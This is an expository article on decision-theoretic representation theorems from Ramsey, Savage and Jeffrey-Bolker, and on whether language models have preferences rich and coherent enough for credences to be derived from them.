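# Decision-theoretic representation theorems and whether language models have preferences rich enough to fix their degrees of belief

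## Deriving beliefs from preferences, and the argument about language models

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on its beliefs and values. Most of it starts with how likely an agent thinks various outcomes are and how much it values each, and works out which option the agent ought to take. Representation theorems do the reverse. They derive numbers for an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences among options, provided those preferences obey certain axioms. Frank Ramsey sketched such a derivation in 1926, Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a rival in the 1960s. They had human agents in mind, but more recently philosophers and economists have asked whether the same derivations could apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and so show what such a system believes and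 how strongly.

### One bet, two unknowns

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains and nothing otherwise. Suppose too that every dollar is worth the same to her over sums this small, so that 10 dollars has a utility of 10. The ticket's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by her credences, which is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. If Ann maximises expected utility, she will choose the ticket over 2 dollars in cash, but 4 dollars over the ticket.

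If we observe only that Ann is indifferent between the ticket and 3 dollars, we can't work out her credence without knowing how much she values money. Her indifference implies a credence of 0.3 if the value of money to her is proportional to the amount, but 0.5 if 10 dollars is worth only twice as much to her as 3 dollars.

One way out is to find comparisons in which the value cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a simple case in which someone chooses between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. Whatever the prize is worth, a preference for the heads bet suggests that this person thinks heads more likely. This inference requires that the prize be worth the same to them however the coin lands.

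### From an ordering to numbers

An agent's preference ordering is its ranking of a set of options, with ties allowed. Decision theorists usually require this ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if the agent prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. On a view popular among economists, a preference is a disposition to choose, which makes completeness easy to satisfy because an agent who has to choose always chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better. They think this judgement explains the choice, and that an agent may lack it.

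How much the numbers mean depends on which options the agent has ranked. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers in that order represent the ranking equally well. If the traveller is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers now measure the relative distances between the options as well as their order. This measurement relies on a preference about a gamble, and finer measurements require preferences about more gambles, many of which nobody will ever offer. Philosophers call this requirement richness: the agent must have preferences over enough options, including finely graded and hypothetical ones, to determine the numbers.

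The lottery had known chances. Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey set themselves a harder task, because for them the agent's own probabilities are part of what the derivation has to deliver. In the typical theorem, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, state it, an agent whose preferences meet a list of constraints can be represented as maximising expected utility relative to a unique probability function and a unique utility function. (A probability function here assigns a credence to every proposition in question, in keeping with the laws of probability.)

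That statement combines two results. The existence result is that at least one pair of credences and utilities yields an expected-utility ranking of the options that matches the agent's own. The uniqueness result concerns how many pairs do this. Edward Elliott states it strongly for the standard theorem, saying that, given the agent's preferences, no other credences and utilities would make her a maximiser of expected utility. Strictly, even in Savage's theorem only the credences are unique. The zero and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, but the traveller's preferences are the same. The choice of scale is harmless, but a theorem that didn't fix the credences would be much less useful for finding out what someone believes. An agent can fail to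 meet the conditions for existence, or meet them all and still have preferences that fit many credence functions.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, go through the steps. The network first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

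$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the leading token gets a probability of about 0.73. At 0.5 it gets 0.88, and at 2 only 0.62. Low temperatures make the output predictable and high ones make it varied.

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. If the text asks who directed *Fight Club*, the program may draw "David" and, on the next pass, "Fincher". The user can also restrict the draw, for instance to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. Since the probabilities depend on all the text so far, the same model behaves differently after different openings. An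 instance is a model together with the text in its context window, which is the text the model uses to compute the probabilities.

The scores come from training, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) divides into two phases. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token from the beginning of a passage and is adjusted slightly to make the true next token more probable. This is repeated over a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network to answer questions and follow instructions. One method continues next-token training on examples of helpful responses. Another has the network generate several answers, collects ratings of them from people or from a second model trained to predict human ratings, and shifts the network towards the highly rated answers. Developers now use similar reward-based training to improve step-by-step reasoning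 and the use of software tools.

### Why the probability of a token is not yet a credence

A language model's credences cannot be read directly off its output probabilities, because those probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions. Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving one from the other and find a problem with each. The simplest rule identifies the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability of the token "Yes" after a question to that effect, but "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would affirm the proposition just as well. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens leaves another problem. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no sum to less than 1. Dividing each total by that sum corrects this but ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express an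 attitude to the proposition. It is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, although the proposition stays the same.

Better bookkeeping might deal with some of this, but it would not fix the mismatch that *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes, which comes from what training rewards. Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards how often people write things, which differs from how often those things are true. Models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Training for correct answers creates a different problem. If a coin is biased towards heads, even slightly, a model predicting a toss will be right most often by always answering "heads", so it should give that token a probability of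 1. Its output would then be the same whether it was mildly confident of heads or sure of it. Token probabilities may still carry some information about credences, but equating the two requires further argument.

If a model's credence is estimated by asking it the same question a hundred times and counting the answers, the result depends partly on the user's settings, because temperature and the sampling rules both change the counts. Keeling and Street think neutral settings could remove this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would guarantee that the remaining frequencies track credences.

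A model can also be asked to write a probability as a number. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this reported probability as an observable distinct from the probability of a single next token and from the probability of a whole continuation, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wagner and Abend recommend the written number for anyone who wants probabilities of events. When the question asks for a probability, the accurate answer is that probability, so the incentive to bet everything on heads disappears. They grant that the numbers models write are often poorly calibrated. For example, noticeably more or fewer than 80 per cent of the claims to which a model assigns 80 per cent may be true. Even good calibration would not prove that the numbers express credences. As Keeling and Street record, engineers who train models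 to state their confidence have pointed out that a model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person.

A traditional way to check what people say they believe is to see how they bet, which is why there is interest in deriving a language model's credences from its choices. Those choices are also made of tokens, so they are still subject to random sampling and sensitive to wording. But the evidence is now a pattern across many choices, and the representation theorems specify what pattern would be enough to fix the model's credences.

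### The argument from missing preferences

The sceptical argument about this route has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent's preferences fix its credences, or are at least the only thing from which anyone can recover them.
2. Recovering credences from preferences takes an ordering that is rich and coherent.
3. Language models have no such ordering.
4. So this route gives language models no credences.

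The conclusion follows from the requirement of a rich and coherent preference ordering and the claim that language models lack one. How much the conclusion matters depends on Premise 1. If preferences fix credences, a language model without the right preferences has no credences. If preferences don't fix credences but are the only evidence of them, the model might have credences that nobody could discover. If preferences are neither, the argument rules out one way of finding a model's credences but not others.

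Both versions of that premise have precedents. Savage defined "more likely than" in terms of preferences between bets, and many economists have distrusted any talk of belief that goes beyond what preferences can establish. The theorems by themselves support neither version. An agent can be represented as having certain beliefs and desires without having them, just as, in Meacham and Weisberg's comparison, a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts this logical point but suggests that the best explanation of why the representation fits may still be that the agent has those beliefs and desires. Premise 1 depends on whether anything besides preference, such as a model's reports or internal states, can give the model a credence or reveal which credence it has.

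"Coherent" in premise 2 means that the ordering obeys the theorem's axioms, including transitivity. The classical theorems also require a very rich ordering. Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that Savage's theorem uses the agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison. Economists have since proved related results for finite sets of choices. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much richness and coherence a derivation needs, and on whether an ordering that falls somewhat short would still yield approximate credences.

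Premise 3 is a claim about particular systems. It depends on whether language models have preferences, whether they rank enough options, and whether their choices are consistent with one another. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that the models have preferences at all.

### The argument from uniqueness

A separate argument grants language models everything that the first one denies them.

1. Preferences give an agent definite credences only if a single credence function fits them.
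2. Even a perfect ordering, complete, coherent and rich, may fit many credence functions.
3. So even a language model with a perfect ordering might get no definite credences by this route.

For example, suppose Ann is indifferent between 10 dollars if it rains and 10 dollars if it stays dry. If money is worth the same to her in either case, her credence in rain is 0.5. But if money is worth four times as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she then needs a taxi, a credence of 0.2 fits just as well, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Her other bets on the weather won't show which credence is right, because the higher value of money in the rain always offsets the lower credence.

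Utility of this kind is called state-dependent because it changes with the state of the world in which the agent receives the outcome. Savage excludes it by assumption. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard theorems therefore cannot correctly represent an agent whose actual utilities are state-dependent, and they think people are arguably such agents. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has a different problem with uniqueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preference ordering can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable.

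Preferences would not need to single out one credence function if a family of them could serve in place of a definite credence, or if further evidence could narrow the family down enough to do so. A language model's preference ordering may fit more than one credence function, depending on which theorem one applies and whether what the model values changes with the state of the world.

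## Ramsey and Savage: degrees of belief from bets

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey does not rely on the known chances used to place Bangkok on the traveller's scale. He first finds a proposition that a person believes to degree one half. He then uses that proposition to measure the person's utilities, and uses the utilities to measure their other credences.

### Ramsey's method

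The starting proposition must be one the agent doesn't care about in itself. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, though they have nothing to do with ethics. A proposition $p$ is ethically neutral for an agent who is indifferent between any two possible worlds that differ only in whether $p$ is true. For most people, the proposition that Norway has an even number of trees would come close.

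Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and compares two gambles. One gives him Cardiff if $p$ is true and Amsterdam if it is false. The other gives him Amsterdam if $p$ is true and Cardiff if it is false. If he is indifferent between the gambles, he believes $p$ to degree one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives this test from expected utility. Write $P(p)$ for his credence in $p$, and $u(C)$ and $u(A)$ for the utilities of Cardiff and Amsterdam. Indifference means that the two expected utilities are equal:

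$$P(p)\,u(C) + (1-P(p))\,u(A) = P(p)\,u(A) + (1-P(p))\,u(C)$$

This rearranges to $(2P(p)-1)(u(C)-u(A)) = 0$. Since he prefers one city to the other, the second factor isn't zero, so $P(p)$ must be 1/2. This holds however much he likes either city, provided $p$ is ethically neutral. If he hoped that $p$ was true, Cardiff with $p$ true would be worth more to him than Cardiff with $p$ false, and the single number $u(C)$ could not represent both values.

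We can now use $p$ like a fair coin. We can set the utility of Cardiff at 100 and Amsterdam at 0, since the scale is arbitrary. If the traveller is indifferent between Lisbon for certain and a gamble that gives him Cardiff if $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, Lisbon has a utility of 50. If he is indifferent between another holiday and a gamble on $p$ between Cardiff and Lisbon, that holiday has a utility of 75. Each round halves every interval, so ten rounds divide the scale into steps of less than 0.1, provided there is an outcome at each midpoint. He can then place any other holiday on the scale by comparing it with these outcomes.

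Suppose he finds in this way that Oslo is worth 70. Now take some other proposition $q$, say that a certain horse will win its next race, and offer him Cardiff if $q$ is true and Amsterdam otherwise. If he is indifferent between this gamble and Oslo for certain, then $70 = P(q) \times 100 + (1-P(q)) \times 0$, and his credence in $q$ is 0.7. In general, when the agent is indifferent between a sure outcome $z$ and a gamble that yields $x$ if $q$ and $y$ otherwise,

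$$P(q) = \frac{u(z)-u(y)}{u(x)-u(y)}$$

Credence is therefore a ratio of two utility differences, so it doesn't depend on the choice of utility scale. If we double every utility and add 20, Amsterdam is worth 20, Oslo 160 and Cardiff 220, and the ratio is 140/200, which is still 0.7.

Ramsey required the ratio to be the same whatever the stakes. With a credence of 0.7, the traveller should value a gamble between outcomes worth 80 and 20 at 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. If he instead values it the same as a sure outcome worth 50, the formula gives him a credence of 0.5 in the same proposition, so his preferences don't determine a single credence.

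The traveller may care whether $q$ is true, since only $p$ has to be ethically neutral. If he is fond of the horse, we have to describe the prize more fully, as Cardiff together with the horse's winning. That fuller outcome has its own place on the scale, which he can find by gambling on $p$ as before.

The formula assumes one law of probability, that the credences in $q$ and not-$q$ add up to 1, as *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. So the method cannot show that someone's credences break this law.

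Philosophers have also questioned whether any proposition could be ethically neutral in the way Ramsey needs. If outcomes are whole possible worlds, $p$ is either true or false in each of them. A world in which $p$ is true can't be the prize for $p$'s being false, so at least one of the two gambles in the test is impossible. Ramsey's remedy was to leave the outcomes vague enough to be compatible with either. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and develops a new one that doesn't use ethical neutrality.

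### Savage's acts

Savage published his theory in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*. The revised second edition (Savage 1972) introduces it with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and three options for an unbroken sixth egg that may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
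| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Each column of the table is a state, a way the world might be that settles everything the agent is uncertain about. An event is a set of states. The cells contain outcomes, which Savage calls consequences. Each row is an act, a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as the same act. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg would ruin the omelette, Savage adds states to cover the possible answers.

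Savage loosely defined an agent as preferring one act to another if they would choose it when those two were the only acts available. He wanted choices to determine what someone prefers and believes. He thought it was beside the point to ask people directly which of two events is more probable, because their answers might have no connection with anything they do except talk. As a compromise, he accepted asking people what they would do in a given situation.

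In the axioms, $f \succsim g$ means that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ or is indifferent between them, $f \succ g$ means that the agent strictly prefers $f$, and $f \sim g$ means that the agent is indifferent. For an event $A$, $f_A h$ is the act that has the outcomes of $f$ in the states where $A$ occurs and the outcomes of $h$ in all the others. An outcome $x$ also stands for the constant act that yields $x$ in every state, so for outcomes $x$ and $y$, $x_A y$ is a bet that yields $x$ if $A$ occurs and $y$ if it doesn't.

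### From choices to a ranking of events

P1 is the axiom that preferences among acts are complete and transitive. For all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$, $f \succsim g$ or $g \succsim f$, and if $f \succsim g$ and $g \succsim h$ then $f \succsim h$. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, which would suit an agent who can't decide, but he guessed that this would prove unproductive.

P2 formalises what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to its value. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he buys, without knowing who will win. This reasoning refers to what the businessman would do if he knew certain things, and Savage had no definition of knowledge in his theory, so he wrote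 an axiom about acts alone. If two acts have the same outcomes wherever $A$ fails to occur, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are:

$$f_A h \succsim g_A h \iff f_A h' \succsim g_A h'$$

P2 lets Savage define preference given an event. To find out whether the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ given $A$, we change the two acts so that they agree outside $A$ and see which one the agent then prefers. P2 guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on how we make them agree. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which in practice means the agent treats it as virtually impossible.

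P3 is the axiom that the ranking of outcomes stays the same whatever event occurs. For every event $A$ that is not null,

$$x_A h \succsim y_A h \iff x \succsim y$$

Savage raises an objection to this himself. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. They would rather have the bathing suit, unless they learn that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replies that the outcomes are really experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. He thinks outcomes described that fully will be ranked the same way in every state.

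P4 is about prizes. Which of two events an agent prefers to bet on must not depend on what the prize is. If $x \succ y$ and $x' \succ y'$, then

$$x_A y \succsim x_B y \iff x'_A y' \succsim x'_B y'$$

P5 is the modest axiom that the agent prefers some outcome $x$ to some other outcome $y$ ($x \succ y$). If it failed, no outcome could serve as the prize in a bet.

These axioms are enough to get from preferences to comparisons of probability. Savage imagines someone holding a brown egg and a white egg, either of which may be bad. We offer a dollar for correctly guessing that one of them is good, and let the person choose which egg to guess on. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, presumably so that the wish for a good breakfast doesn't interfere with the bet. If the person stakes the dollar on the brown egg, Savage takes them to think it more probable that the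 brown egg is good. In general, $A$ is at least as probable as $B$ for an agent if, for a prize $x$ that is better than $y$,

$$x_A y \succsim x_B y$$

Both bets offer the same prize, which by P3 is worth having whichever event occurs, so they differ only in which event they pay on. P4 ensures that the preference between them would be the same if the prize were a penny or a car instead of a dollar.

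The resulting ranking of events shares a property with ordinary probabilities. If an event $D$ can't occur together with $A$ or with $B$, then $A$ is at least as probable as $B$ exactly when "$A$ or $D$" is at least as probable as "$B$ or $D$". This follows from P2. Bets on "$A$ or $D$" and on "$B$ or $D$" both pay the prize if $D$ occurs. Cancelling that prize in both leaves a bet on $A$ and a bet on $B$. The preference between the two bets has to stay the same, since we changed only an outcome they shared.

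### From the ranking to numbers

A ranking of events may still fit many sets of numbers. Suppose there are only two states, rain and no rain, and Ann would rather bet on rain. Her credence in rain could be 0.51 or 0.99. With more states, the ranking sometimes does fix the numbers. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four states, in which the agent thinks three are equally probable and the fourth is as probable as any two of those together. The only probabilities that fit are 1/5 for each of the three and 2/5 for the fourth. But this works only because the ranking contains the right ties. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959, as Savage reports in his second edition, that some rankings of finitely many events satisfy all the conditions so far but fit no probabilities.

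Savage's solution is P6, by which the agent can cut the set of states into events so small that none of them matters much. If $f \succ g$, then for any outcome $x$, however good or bad, there are events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that divide up the whole set of states, such that for every $i$

$$x_{E_i} f \succ g \quad \text{and} \quad f \succ x_{E_i} g$$

Suppose Ann would rather bet on rain than on her team winning. Now let the bet on her team also pay if twenty coin tosses produce one particular sequence of heads and tails, out of more than a million possible sequences. She should still prefer to bet on rain. If this addition changes her preference, she can imagine more tosses. Savage notes that she need not think the coin fair. He could have assumed that the states divide into any number of equally probable events, as Bruno de Finetti had done, but he thought P6 easier to accept. Together with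 the other axioms, P6 implies de Finetti's assumption.

The equally probable events serve as a ruler. Divide the states into eight of them, as three tosses of a fair coin would. If Ann thinks rain more probable than any two of the eight but less probable than any three, her credence in rain is between 2/8 and 3/8. Ten tosses give 1,024 events. If she now places rain between 307 and 308 of them, her credence is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Savage's proof takes this to the limit. For each $n$ he divides the states into $n$ events that are as nearly equal as the proof needs, and finds $k(B,n)$, the largest number of them that together are no more probable than $B$. He then defines

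$$P(B) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{k(B,n)}{n}$$

and shows that the limit exists, that $P$ obeys the laws of probability, and that no other probability function agrees with the ranking.

### Utilities and the theorem

Ramsey measured utilities first and credences second, while Savage does the reverse. Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery, and Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. He can then use the method of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived utilities from preferences among lotteries with given chances. The traveller placed Bangkok in the same way, except that the chances now come from the agent's own preferences.

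P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If an act $f$ is at least as good, given $A$, as each single outcome that $g$ might yield in $A$, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$ given $A$. Writing $\succsim_A$ for preference given $A$,

$$\text{if } f \succsim_A g(s) \text{ for every state } s \text{ in } A, \text{ then } f \succsim_A g$$

and the same holds with $\succsim_A$ reversed throughout. Savage constructs a preference ordering that satisfies the other six axioms and breaks this one, so P7 is doing some work.

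The theorem can now be stated exactly. If an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there is a probability function $P$ on events and a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succsim g \iff \int u(f(s))\,dP(s) \;\geq\; \int u(g(s))\,dP(s)$$

For an act with finitely many outcomes, the integral is the probability-weighted sum used for Ann's rain ticket. The function $P$ is unique, and $u$ is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, meaning that another utility function $u'$ fits the same preferences if and only if $u' = au + b$ for some numbers $a > 0$ and $b$. The axioms also imply that utility is bounded, as Savage learned after the first edition, so utilities cannot grow without limit as outcomes get better.

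$P$ is unique only in the sense that no other probability function on these events fits the preferences by the expected-utility rule, as Elliott (2017) explains in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. If we allow a different rule, or numbers that break the laws of probability, other representations may fit. Doubling all of an agent's credences, for instance, doubles the value of every act and so preserves their order. This freedom to rescale is harmless, because *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that when exactly one probability function fits, any other credences that fit by the same weighted-sum rule are multiples of it. The ratios between credences therefore reflect something in the preferences, while assigning 1 to certainty is a convention. The uniqueness of $P$ also depends on the assumption that each outcome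 has the same utility in every state, which the example of Ann's taxi gave us reason to question.

### Breaking the sure-thing principle

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people find sensible but that violate P2. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, gives the three-colour version. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets on its colour pays 1 or nothing.

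| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing that shared payoff from 0 to 1 turns them into the bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow. Under P2 the preference should stay the same, but it reverses.

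This is a more serious problem for Savage's derivation than slight imprecision would be. On his definition, the first choice shows that the agent thinks red more probable than black, so $P(R) > P(B)$. The second shows that $P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y)$, so $P(B) > P(R)$. No probability function satisfies both inequalities, so the existence part of the theorem fails for these preferences and the question of uniqueness doesn't arise. Dividing the states more finely won't help, because the ranking of events still lacks the property that P2 guarantees.

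Savage compared violations of his axioms to mistakes in logic, which a person would want to correct on noticing them. Formenti thinks the Ellsberg choices are defensible, at least when the stakes are high, and traces the theories economists built to accommodate them. One, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, replaces the single probability function with a set of them and values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the set includes every possible mix of black and yellow balls. The bet on red is then worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, since there may be no black balls. The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, and the bet on red or yellow only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. These values reproduce the usual choices. Schmeidler's other theory keeps a single number for each event but drops the rule that the numbers for incompatible events add up. In this example,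 black and yellow could each get 0 while "black or yellow" gets 2/3.

So representation theorems can still apply to an agent who breaks P2 in Ellsberg's way. Theorems with weaker axioms derive something like beliefs from the agent's preferences, but they yield a range of probabilities, or numbers that don't add up as probabilities do, instead of a definite credence. Which of these the agent's choices support depends on how they break the axiom, and choices that reversed at random would support neither.

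### What the derivations demand of an agent

Both methods require a great many preferences. Ramsey's agent must have preferences involving an ethically neutral proposition believed to degree exactly one half, and involving outcomes that fill the midpoints of the value scale. Savage's agent must rank every act in a very large set, which in the simplest presentation contains every function from states to outcomes.

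In the omelette example, the table has two states and six different outcomes, so there are 36 functions from states to outcomes. P1 requires the cook to have preferences among all 36, although only three are things the cook can do. One of the others is the constant act that yields "five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted" in both states, which would require the cook to waste a good sixth egg even if the sixth egg is rotten. Elliott remarks that such acts are metaphysically impossible when some states rule out the outcome. Yet Savage needs constant acts, because he defines the ranking of outcomes as the ranking of the constant acts that yield them, and P3 and P4 both refer to that ranking.

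Savage's answer to the picnic objection makes the problem with constant acts worse. To keep the order of outcomes the same in every state, as P3 requires, he asks us to describe them fully, as a swim with friends rather than the ownership of a bathing suit. But the more fully we describe an outcome, the more states it conflicts with. Nobody can swim with friends at a picnic nowhere near water, so no act can have that outcome in every state. Coarser descriptions would make constant acts possible but threaten P3. Savage concedes that sure outcomes are an idealisation. A man deciding whether to buy a convertible may treat the car as an outcome, but its value to him depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and on much else that he doesn't know.

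Even preferences among possible acts can be difficult to observe. Savage describes a man who is hot and would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim, and we don't learn how he ranks the other two. If we then offer him the shower or the beer, we learn only which he prefers when he already has a swim. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, knowing that we will then draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly, but it works only for prizes that someone can provide, so it doesn't help with impossible acts.

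P6 requires infinitely many states. Lecture notes from MIT explain that, on Savage's probability function, any event with positive probability must contain a smaller event with any given fraction of that probability. With finitely many states, the least probable state that isn't null can't be divided further, so the theory doesn't apply. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* reports that P6 is usually seen as a useful simplifying assumption, and few people regard it as a requirement of rationality. An agent who considers only a dozen states may be coherent and still fail to satisfy it.

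Such an agent's preferences might still fix unique credences, even if their ranking of events is too coarse to do so. The same paper proves a theorem for finite sets of states and outcomes by following Ramsey in deriving utilities before probabilities. It assumes that at least one event is exactly as probable as its opposite, and uses bets on that event to establish that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility. The agent's preferences between bets on other events then fix the probabilities of those events. If an agent is indifferent between one unit of utility if $E$ occurs and three units if it doesn't, $E$ must be three times as probable as its opposite, so the agent's credence in $E$ is 0.75.

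The argument from missing preferences depends on the claim that recovering credences takes a very rich preference ordering. This is true of Savage's theorem, but the richness can come from a finely graded set of outcomes instead of an endlessly divisible set of states. The finite theorem still requires complete and transitive preferences, and suitable bets on every state that isn't null, but it doesn't require infinitely many states.

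### Acts and outcomes without credences

Even if an agent satisfies all seven axioms, the theorem leaves out much of what the agent presumably has credences about. Savage's $P$ assigns numbers to events, which are sets of states. Elliott points out that propositions about the agent's own acts and their outcomes are not events.

The omelette example has only two states, and so four events: the egg is good, the egg is rotten, it is one or the other, and it is neither. "The cook will break the egg into the bowl" is not an event, because the cook may or may not do that in either state. Nor is "there will be a six-egg omelette", which depends partly on what the cook does. Elliott gives the example that he is highly confident he will eat dinner tomorrow. Whether he does depends on his own choices, so the proposition is not an event in Savage's sense, and the theorem assigns it no credence.

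Adding detail to the states doesn't solve the problem. If each state specifies what the cook does, we can no longer compare how different acts would turn out in the same state, which is the purpose of the table. The difficulty arises whenever a state is compatible both with performing some act and with not performing it. Elliott finds it in most later theorems that treat acts as functions from states to outcomes, including many designed for agents who don't maximise expected utility.

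Some philosophers see no gap here. Wolfgang Spohn thought it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control, since a person who is deciding what to do should not be predicting it. But Elliott thinks people can have credences about the acts they are considering. Even someone who agrees with Spohn about acts may find it hard to accept that a person has no credence about tomorrow's dinner.

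Elliott argues that preferences among Savage's acts put no interesting constraint on how $P$ could be extended to cover the missing propositions. Many extended credence functions would fit those preferences equally well, including some that differ over which of two outcomes is more probable and some that violate the laws of probability. Something else, perhaps the agent's evidence, would have to determine which extension is right. If evidence helps determine how confident Elliott is about dinner, he sees no reason why it should not also help determine how confident he is about events. He therefore doubts that preferences completely determine an agent's credences even for the propositions that Savage's theorem covers.

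## Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory allows the credence about tomorrow's dinner that Savage's leaves out. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions. The agent has a credence in each proposition and a view of how good it would be if that proposition were true.

### Preferring one piece of news to another

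In Jeffrey's theory, an agent prefers one proposition, $X$, to another, $Y$, if she would rather learn that $X$ is true than that $Y$ is (Joyce 2000, *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*). She need not have any influence over either. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you can't affect the weather. An act, such as breaking the egg into the bowl, is a proposition that the agent can make true, and she ranks it alongside propositions about the weather.

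Desirability is a number for how welcome the news would be. Most propositions can be true in more than one way, and the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Write $A \vee B$ for "$A$ or $B$". If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, then

$$\mathrm{des}(A \vee B) = P(A \mid A \vee B)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(B \mid A \vee B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)$$

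where $P(A \mid A \vee B)$ is the agent's credence in $A$ on the supposition that one of the two is true, which equals $P(A)/(P(A)+P(B))$.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's own outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. If a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10, a swim with cramp has −20, and the chance of cramp is 0.1, the swim has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. But a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the −20 is itself an average. However finely we divide the outcomes, the value of each still depends on what the agent believes. Savage needed utilities for outcomes and expected utilities for acts, whereas Jeffrey uses desirability for both.

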